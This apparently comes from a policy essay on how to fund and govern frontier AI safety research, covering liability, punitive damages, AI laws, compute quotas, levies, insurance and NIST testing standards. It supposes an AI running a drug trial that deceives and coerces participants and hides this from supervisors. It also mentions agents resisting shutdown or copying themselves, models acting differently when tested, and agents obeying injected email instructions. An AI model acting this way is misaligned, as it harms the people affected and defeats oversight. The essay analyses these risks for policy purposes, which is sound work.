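Many developers could also escape lawsuits. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victims may never learn which model he used, or that he used one. Even if they do, they must show that the developer's conduct caused the loss. Shavell proposes raising damages when harm is hard to trace. If victims can identify the responsible company in only a quarter of cases, courts would have to award four times the harm in those cases to give the company the right incentive. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the effects of greenhouse gases. That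 may be true of an agent acting under a customer's account, but it is much less likely to be true of a model that anyone can download and modify.

Lawsuits can save administrative costs because they are needed only after harm, while regulators have to check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce than regulation. Each lawsuit is expensive, however. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the American vaccine injury scheme, which replaces lawsuits with an administrative process. Frontier AI is also unusually cheap to inspect, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A regulator that tests one model before release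 may prevent thousands of separate claims.

Together, the tests favour liability for ordinary harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to pay for. They favour regulation for catastrophes, although officials may not know what to require. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* similarly concludes that, for accidents in general, using both is usually better than either alone when regulators know too little about the risk and companies sometimes avoid paying.

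### Harm larger than a company's assets

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has $50bn in assets and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1bn, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50m. It would refuse to spend $200m on removing the risk, although the benefit to society would be five times the cost. If the possible harm doubled to $2 trillion, the developer's expected loss would still be $50m. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which sets out Weil's position, uses the example of an AI system that kills a million people to argue that a company has no financial reason to prevent further harm once the damages exceed what it and its insurers can pay.

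Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, when a company has caused limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to reflect how much worse the harm could have been.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2bn, which is divided among the 100 people as punitive damages, so each receives $20m in addition to $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

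Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the full formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages: S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA). N is the expected harm too large for the company to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share. In the drug trial, that share is one hundredth.

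The last part, EP / EA, measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by 10%. EA is the average across all the injuries the company could pay for. If EP were half of EA, each plaintiff in the drug trial would receive $10m instead of $20m.

This adjustment is meant to stop developers from preventing the warning signs without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged that developers might do this and said the formula should therefore give heavy weight to how much preventing the warning signs also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

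Another difficulty is that near misses may be rare. If the drug-trial failure had only a 10% chance of happening, a $2bn award would cost the developer $200m on average, a tenth of the risk it created. To raise that average to $2bn, the award would have to be $20bn, which might bankrupt the company. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly when warning signs are unlikely. It therefore suits dangers that tend to appear first in small accidents, but does little about a model that behaves well until it can do great harm.

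American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the constitutional right to due process makes them wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Legislators could drop the requirement for malice or recklessness, but not the due process constraint.

Juries would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests testing whether a model can follow particular routes to a catastrophe, and then how likely it is to do so. Adding up the expected harm from these routes would give a minimum figure. He points out that every policy to reduce AI risk, including a research grant, depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. But a funder whose estimate is wrong by a factor of ten can still choose a useful project, while the same error would change the drug-trial award from $2bn to $200m or $20bn.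 Public funding for better tests would make this form of liability more practical.

Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February in which Weil was to combine strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance. He doesn't claim these would cover everything. If one company publishes a model, a rival learns from it and the resulting race makes a third company careless, no court would hold the first company responsible. Developers may also be unable to stop a foreign state from stealing their models, however much they would have to pay afterwards.

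### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. From August 2026, the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

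California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500m. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1m for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

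Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. When *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described the federal proposals in September, Representative Lori Trahan's office listed SB 315 with the California and New York laws as laws that federal rules would take over.

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced those rules in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill's requirements for developers depend on their size. They include model documentation, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic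 risk".

The bill has not passed. As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but she had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared on November 29. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what form AI legislation will now take. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

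Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require companies to be able to stop or shut down their most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20m a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach at Hugging Face in July began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover similar incidents.

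None of these laws or bills simply orders developers to do research. Some of the duties could lead to it anyway.

| Duty | Where it appears | Research it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | California, New York, FRONTIER Act | Probably little, since the developer decides what to promise |
| Test with state-of-the-art methods | European Union | Better tests, although a developer that improves them also makes its own duty stricter |
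| Let independent auditors assess risk controls | FRONTIER Act | Ways to measure the risk that remains |
| Report serious incidents | European Union, California, New York, FRONTIER Act | Monitoring of models, although a company that doesn't look for incidents has fewer to report |
| Keep the ability to shut systems down | AI Kill Switch Act | Ways to control agents that copy themselves or resist shutdown |

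Larger penalties strengthen these incentives. A developer facing a $1m fine in California will pay for competent staff and paperwork, but it won't start a $50m research programme to avoid the fine. A fine of three per cent of worldwide turnover could justify such a programme.

### Rules that apply only to downstream firms

Many people use AI through a company that has adapted someone else's general-purpose model for hospitals, banks or schools. A government might regulate only the company that adapted the model, because the harm would occur where people use the product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak rule of this kind can make the product less safe.

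In the simplest version of the model, the developer first chooses how much safety to build in, and the adapter can then add more. Safer products bring in more revenue. Suppose that revenue equals the final safety level, the two companies share it equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

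Suppose the law now requires the adapter to bring the product's safety to 0.4. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the adapter has to make up the difference. The adapter spends 0.16 and earns 0.2, so it stays in business. The developer also earns 0.2 and spends nothing, so it makes more than it did before. The product's safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

With these numbers, a requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the legal minimum. A requirement of 0.5 or more can't reduce the safety of a product that still reaches the market. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule is harmful. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of the model in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found that weak rules aimed mainly at the adapter could backfire.

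Regulating both companies gives a better result. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on a voluntary agreement, because the adapter would gain by cutting back on safety once the developer had paid for its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

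The result depends on the assumptions that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule strictly, that customers pay more for safety, and that the adapter can replace whatever safety the developer leaves out. The last assumption is doubtful for frontier models. A hospital software company can filter a model's answers, but it probably can't remove a hidden tendency to deceive. If the company knew about the problem, it might refuse to use the model, and the developer would lose the revenue. If the company didn't know, it could meet a badly designed requirement with an unsafe product.

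The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act avoid this mistake because they apply to the companies that train the models. The danger is greater if Congress does not regulate frontier developers and expects regulators of medicine, banking and other industries to deal with AI.

### Requiring what nobody knows how to do

Critics of mandates object that a law can't require a method that doesn't exist. Weil, who supports liability, also argues that no set of rules could make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. If so, research would have to come first, which seems to favour public funding.

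Process duties avoid part of the problem because they require steps developers already know how to take. A developer can test for dangerous abilities, write down the results, report accidents and let an auditor see its records without knowing how to make a model safe. Researchers may learn from the results which problems to study. But the duties may also become paperwork, especially if regulators check only that tests were completed and not what the developer did about the failures.

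Performance duties require a result and let the developer choose the method. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, defined acceptable risk reduction as enough to make a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors would have assessed whether a developer's precautions achieved this. Suppose a model offers $1bn of benefits and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of $100m, and fail if the chance were 1 in 100, an expected loss of $10bn.

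No auditor can reliably tell those two models apart today. Even for a simple fault that is safe to trigger, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it detected a test. A performance duty therefore depends on research into measurement, which individual developers have limited reason to fund.

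Technology forcing goes further by setting a requirement that nobody can meet yet, usually with a deadline some years away. It can reward invention in a way that liability doesn't. If only one developer meets the requirement, it has the market to itself until its rivals catch up. That reward also gives it a reason to keep its safety method secret, unless the law makes it share or license the method. Developers may also all do nothing and tell the government that the requirement is impossible, which officials will find hard to verify. The best evidence on how often technology forcing works comes from pollution control, which a later section examines.

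If developers can't meet the requirement, the government must either relax it or stop them from releasing new models. Some supporters of regulation would welcome the delay.

### Time against researchers

A forum post, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, compares the value of money with the value of delay, which gives researchers more time to make AI systems safe before someone builds one far more capable than people. In its rough model, doubling the time doubles progress, while doubling the number of trained researchers multiplies progress by only about 1.4, because some work has to happen in sequence and extra people can't always speed it up.

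The model amounts to P = k × T × √N, where P is progress, T is time, N is the number of trained researchers and k is how productive their work is. A long delay might double N as well as T, because more people would have time to train, and progress would then be about 2.8 times as great. Matching this with money alone would require eight times as many researchers. The post puts spending on AI safety at up to $0.2bn a year, so eight times that would be up to $1.6bn.

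The post doesn't conclude that regulation is the better goal, since $1.6bn a year looks easy to obtain by comparison. Its guess is that doubling the available time might mean a ten-year delay costing technology companies $5 trillion. The companies would fight that, by the same guess, and both the United States and China would have to agree to it. The politics have since changed somewhat. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace, as WLRN reports, although President Trump dismissed the idea.

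The numbers are guesses, and half of the model is true by definition, since the post defines progress so that doubling the time doubles it. The post also assumes that the number of trained researchers grows in proportion to funding, which is unlikely in the short run. A pause could also make each year of research less productive, because safety researchers would have less advanced models to study. The post allows for this by letting k fall. If doubling the researchers doubled progress, matching the long delay would take a fourfold increase in funding instead of an eightfold one.

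Most of the duties in current laws would delay a model by weeks or months, if at all. If researchers have five years left and a testing requirement adds three months, they gain 5% more time, and in the post's model progress also rises by 5%. About 10% more researchers would achieve the same for roughly $20m a year. A testing rule may be worth having to catch dangerous models, but for a delay this short, funding more research is probably a cheaper way to make progress. The argument for time over money is much stronger for a pause lasting years, which is also far harder to get through a legislature.

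## The case for making developers pay for research

None of the laws in the previous section requires frontier developers to pay for safety research, but a law could. Supporters of such a requirement think that the companies creating the risk should pay to study it, and doubt that competing companies will spend enough voluntarily.

A government could require each developer to put a minimum share of its budget or computing power into safety research. It could instead collect a levy from developers for a common fund, or make them buy insurance from a shared pool that pays for research. These designs differ in who controls the research.

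| Design | Who chooses the research | Who sees the results | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share | The developer | The developer alone, unless the law requires publication | Whether the money or computing power really went to safety research |
| Levy | The fund's managers or its expert reviewers | Everyone, if the fund requires publication | Whether the developer paid the right amount |
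| Insurance pool | The insurer, which the developers may own jointly | The pool's members, and others if the insurer publishes | Whether the developer holds the required cover |

### A minimum share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and calls for safety funding comparable with funding for capabilities. The paper does not derive the one-third figure from an estimate of how much risk the research would remove.

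Their list of research areas is wider than the definition of safety research used here. Besides interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, it includes ways to reduce bias and to defend society against AI-enabled attacks. For public funders, a third would be a huge change. It would be about $1.1bn of the $3.3bn that American civilian agencies spent on AI research in fiscal 2025.

Bengio and colleagues wanted binding rules on audits and risk assessment but did not propose making the one-third share a legal duty. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a legal minimum, measured in computing power, in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, meaning research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5%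 for making models more capable. Developers could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to outside non-profit groups.

The proposal is mainly meant to slow AI development, and the safety minimum gives companies something useful to do with the computers freed by the slowdown. The group worked out its ideas in about a week and calls them tentative. It would start the safety minimum at around 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. It also recommends an early trial with a minimum of 5% to 20%.

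A required share of computing power is harder to pad with salaries and office costs than a required share of a budget. But it helps only research that needs a lot of computing power, and Bengio and colleagues warn that bigger training runs alone won't solve the main safety problems. A company could meet the minimum and still employ too few people with good ideas.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI voluntarily promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

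*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), by Jeremy Kahn in Fortune, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to that share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker later reported that the team received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

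OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it maintained that it was keeping the promise. Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four other senators asked whether it would honour the pledge, and the company replied that it would do so over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company". Both accounts could be true if the Superalignment team received very little while OpenAI counted other teams' work, such as testing products before release, towards the total.

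The wording made the promise hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

A law could avoid these problems by defining the base, the period and the work that counts. It would also have to specify which chips count, since a developer could otherwise meet its quota with old hardware it no longer needed. The harder problem is that the pledge had no outside auditor and no penalty for breaking it, so a team that was refused chips could only complain or resign.

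### Who gives up the computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares two ways to provide extra computing power for safety, taking it from customers or taking it from capability research. Gan models one developer during an 18-month period of rapid progress, which begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

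The developer starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. If it keeps this split, the chance of a catastrophe, defined here as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75%.

Knowledge from safety research reduces all later danger, so it is worth more when gained early. At first, half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so tripling that power speeds up overall learning by about 37%.

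A regulator tries to minimize the chance of the catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no stage of AI progress may arrive more than a year late.

Taking the computing power from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days per percentage point. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a point taken from research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers. However, customers wait longer for better models and for the computers that capability research will release when it is finished.

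Which source is better therefore depends on how many of those computers customers can use afterwards. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of computing power. Under the best fixed split that takes computing power only from customers, their share is 35.2% during the period. If it then jumps to 95%, their service becomes 64% more valuable, so waiting for the increase sacrifices a lot of value. If it rises only to 45%, the gain is 13%, and waiting sacrifices little. The two sources are equally good when the gain is 34%, which corresponds to a later customer share of 63.5%. If the later share is higher than that, only customers should give up computing power. If it is lower, capability research should give up some too.

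| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Modelled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Fixed split, customers give up computing power | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Extra safety research early, customers give up computing power | 50% | More than a third at first, 5% in the second half | The rest | 51% |

In these results, the timing of the extra safety research matters more than where its resources come from. Doing it early lowers the risk by almost seven points compared with a fixed split, because computing power is still scarce and models are weaker, so the services customers lose are less valuable. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further point at this budget.

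None of these percentages is an estimate of real risk. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% figure "for the sake of example" and also gave a figure of 40% for the risk under careful regulation. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, and the fall to 51% partly results from that assumption. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the same policy reduces it to 14%.

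The threshold also depends on how much of a developer's computing power capability research uses at the start. In the model, if that share is more than 64%, some of the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from this figure that capability research should give up the computing power. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

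Gan's model doesn't include rivals' reactions, and it assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its computers. It also measures lost services rather than money, so it doesn't show whether shareholders or customers would bear the financial cost. The model is most useful for showing what a minimum-share law leaves open if it sets only one percentage. A law that required 15% for safety without restricting the other 85% would let the developer decide whether to slow its own research or serve fewer customers.

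### A levy or a tax on chips

With a levy, developers would pay into a fund and someone else would choose the research. This directly addresses the problem of the four developers who each waited for another to pay for a shared invention. American nuclear companies already pay fees that fund their regulator, so compulsory payments of this kind have a precedent.

The idea appears to have received less detailed study than minimum shares. Gan notes that Charles Jones raises it on the last page of his 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk. Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run their models, should pay for safety research.

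Even a low levy could raise a lot of money. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $5.56bn in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing Gan cites. A 1% levy on that would raise about $56m a quarter, or $220m a year, from one company, which is at least twice AISI's regular budget. Setting a minimum share for research of 25% of the same spending would yield about $1.4bn a quarter, but the developer would keep control of the money.

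A tax on chips would be easy to collect because few companies sell the most advanced ones. But it would also fall on universities, hospitals and other buyers that don't train frontier models, and a developer that had already bought its chips would pay nothing on them. A levy on frontier developers' computing costs would be better targeted, but tax officials would have to inspect those companies' accounts and decide how to treat computers the companies rent abroad.

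Officials wouldn't need to decide which of a developer's projects counted as safety research, because the developer would owe the same levy whatever it worked on. But the developer might then cut its own safety team and argue that it had already paid for safety research through the levy. If the law tried to prevent this by letting companies deduct their own safety spending, officials would have to define safety research.

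The fund's researchers would also need access to the models, which funding alone wouldn't give them. The law could have developers provide part of the levy as computing time and model access, similar to the AI Futures Project's option of donating computing power to non-profit groups. Developers would then have to cooperate with researchers they hadn't chosen, but they could do so slowly.

### An insurance pool

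Compulsory insurance could pay for research without a government fund. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists research among the things insurers have done to reduce claims, along with enforcing safety codes and auditing customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could benefit from a law requiring insurance, although it did not fund the article.

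Trout blames the underfunding of safety research on spillovers and on the fixed costs developers must pay upfront. An insurer that covers all the leading developers can pay for a method that makes accidents less likely at every company and save on claims from all of them. Competing insurers would lose this advantage, because the research each one paid for would also reduce the others' claims.

Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The developers' premiums would in effect fund a joint research venture. The developers would have reason to share safety methods, since they would all pay for an accident at the most careless member.

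Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form without government help, and the design depends on several conditions:

- The law must require developers to buy the insurance, and the requirement should cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Customers and competition already give companies some reason to prevent smaller product failures.
- It must ban pure captives, insurers that belong entirely to the one company they insure. A captive would pay for research only if that company gained enough by itself.
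- Courts or a compensation scheme must make developers pay for harm, or the insurer will have no claims to reduce. Trout thinks insurance would work best if developers paid without proof of fault, or if the law made one party responsible for all claims.
- The insurer must watch its members closely enough to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

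Insurers often fail at the last of these. Critics Trout cites have found insurers charging too little to win business and encouraging customers to comply superficially or hide information. A single mutual insurer wouldn't have to undercut rivals, but it would be owned by the companies it is supposed to discipline, and they might vote for low premiums and lenient inspections.

The limit on the insurer's payments is another weakness. Suppose a policy pays up to $10bn and a research project would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The project is worth $1bn to society but saves the insurer only $10m in expected claims, so the insurer would not spend $20m on it. An insurance pool would probably fund research on accidents it could afford, but too little on the worst ones. Raising the limit would help, but more cover also gives developers more reason to be careless.

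### Relabelling

A developer that must devote a share of its resources to safety will be tempted to relabel existing work as safety research, because some of that work improves both safety and sales. Company records may not reveal this. Anthropic estimates that safety received about 6% of its research computing power, but Gan points out that the figure covers one week and relies on staff's best efforts at labelling. The company manages its computers as one pool and doesn't assess their use task by task. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for auditors, but it doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research that they could check.

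The AI Futures Project would rely on publication instead of asking officials to separate the two kinds of research. A company that used the reserved computing power to improve its products would bear the full cost, and its competitors could copy the results. Auditors would mainly check that companies had published everything.

This gives companies a good reason not to label valuable capability research as safety research, but it doesn't make them do good safety research. They could spend the quota on repetitive tests or on improvements their rivals already know about. The group also suggests that auditors confirm the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability discoveries in its own models. The minimum could then rise to offset that gain. Auditors would need great expertise, and developers would dispute their estimates.

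A minimum also achieves nothing if developers already meet it. If research used 70% of Anthropic's computing power, 6% of that would be about 4% of the total, so a 5% minimum would barely change the company's behaviour, though it might affect less careful rivals more.

### Secrecy and relevance

Developers can reasonably object that publication would expose their trade secrets. To avoid this, they might run the required experiments on old code and weaker models, and the results might not apply to their best systems. Publishing everything could also help attackers, for example by explaining how to switch off a model's safeguards.

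The AI Futures Project accepts that more openness can make the research less relevant. It would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and auditors would approve any further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure companies published any capability advances. That seems a workable compromise for most experiments, but it returns much of the difficult judgement to the auditors.

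Secrecy limits the other designs in different ways. Levy-funded researchers can publish freely but may be able to study only what developers allow. An insurance pool can examine its members' systems in confidence, but it has little reason to share its findings with developers outside the pool, even though one of their models could cause the next accident.

### Small firms

Requiring every developer to spend the same percentage on research would still burden small companies more, because the cost of checking compliance doesn't shrink in proportion to their size. If embedded auditors cost $5m a year, that is 0.05% of the budget of a developer spending $10bn and 10% of the budget of one spending $50m. Large developers might welcome rules that their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

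The simplest reply is to exempt small firms. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and to focus on the few most powerful systems. Trout's insurance requirement would cover only a few major developers. A chip tax is the hardest to adapt because the seller may not know how the buyer will use the chips, so small companies would probably have to claim refunds.

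Exemptions need a threshold, and any fixed number will become outdated as computing gets cheaper. A small company may also adapt a powerful model that someone else released. The Institute for Progress suggests a trigger based on risk. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to serving customers. Small firms doing ordinary work would pay nothing, and large ones would pay only when the danger justified it. But the research would start late, and reliable tests for when a developer had crossed the threshold would already have to exist.

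## The case for standards and measurement

Many of the proposals described so far depend on measurements that nobody can yet make well. Weil's juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act's auditors would have to judge how much risk remains after a developer's precautions. Supporters of standards conclude that agreed tests and specifications should come first, because buyers, insurers, courts and regulators need a way to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

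In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a safe AI assistant and $40,000 for one that sometimes leaks patients' records. The safe assistant costs $80,000 to provide and the leaky one $30,000. If the hospital can't tell them apart and expects half the products to be safe, it will pay at most $70,000 for either. The safe assistant then loses money and its maker withdraws it, so the hospital ends up with a leaky one. A reliable test would let the maker of the safe assistant charge up to $100,000 and keep selling it.

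A test helps the market in this way only if the fault harms the buyer. Dealing with harm to outsiders still requires a law or a lawsuit, but a regulator or judge will also need a way to measure whether the developer took enough care.

### From research to legal force

A research result passes through several stages before it can become a binding requirement. The table shows these stages for one fault, an AI agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email.

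| Stage | Example | Where public money enters |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers find that agents obey the instructions, and why | Grants and government laboratories |
| Measurement method | A set of test emails, a rule for counting failures and a number of repeats | Government scientists and secret test data |
| Standard | Developers, buyers and officials agree on one method and a maximum failure rate | First drafts, and support for groups that can't afford to take part |
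| Conformity test | A laboratory checks whether a product meets the standard | Approval of laboratories, although the seller usually pays for the test |
| Legal or contractual force | A law, contract or insurance policy requires a pass | Government purchasing and enforcement |

The middle stages are cheap compared with training a model, but spillovers give each company a reason to leave them to someone else.

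NIST's publications are mostly voluntary, but government purchasing rules make some of them binding. Federal contractors, for example, must follow SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says NIST's 2026 draft on securing AI data centres could be included in contracts too. This would not require a new law, which appeals to people who doubt that Congress will regulate developers.

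Public money also pays for the first drafts of some standards. In its Zero Drafts pilot, NIST collects comments, writes a preliminary text and plans to hand it to a private standards organisation. The first draft, on the documents developers publish about their models, came out in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). A planned draft on testing would give general guidance on choosing tests for a particular system, and NIST wants it to fit with international standards.

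Some tests are useful only while the questions stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on the answers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on data nobody else has. A public body suits this job better than a company that sells models, though it has to keep paying for new questions.

### What CAISSI does

CAISSI stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

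The centre tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

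The centre also writes guidance on how to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), running it and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with checkable answers that are stable over time. They work less well when the task changes or people are involved, as they are in many of the most worrying cases.

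*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes how a companion NIST publication on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on that benchmark is 80%. If the 200 are a random sample of a much larger set, its accuracy on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%. A contract that required 82% accuracy would therefore need to specify which of the two it meant and how sure the buyer had to be.

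NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, the extent to which AI helps people do harmful tasks. The draft opened for comment on November 24, 2026, and comments are due by February 22. A benchmark can show that a model knows a lot about viruses, but a novice may be unable to use that knowledge, or may find it just as easily in a library. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, ideally assigned at random.

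Suppose 100 people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with an AI model's help, and another 100 attempt it without. Thirty succeed with the model and 20 without it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the model might have made no difference. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 10 points. A study that large costs far more than running a benchmark, and a new model may come out before it ends. If researchers agreed on methods, they could at least combine results from several small studies.

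### Standards for agents

AI agents are harder to test than chatbots because they carry out a series of actions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher moving to the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

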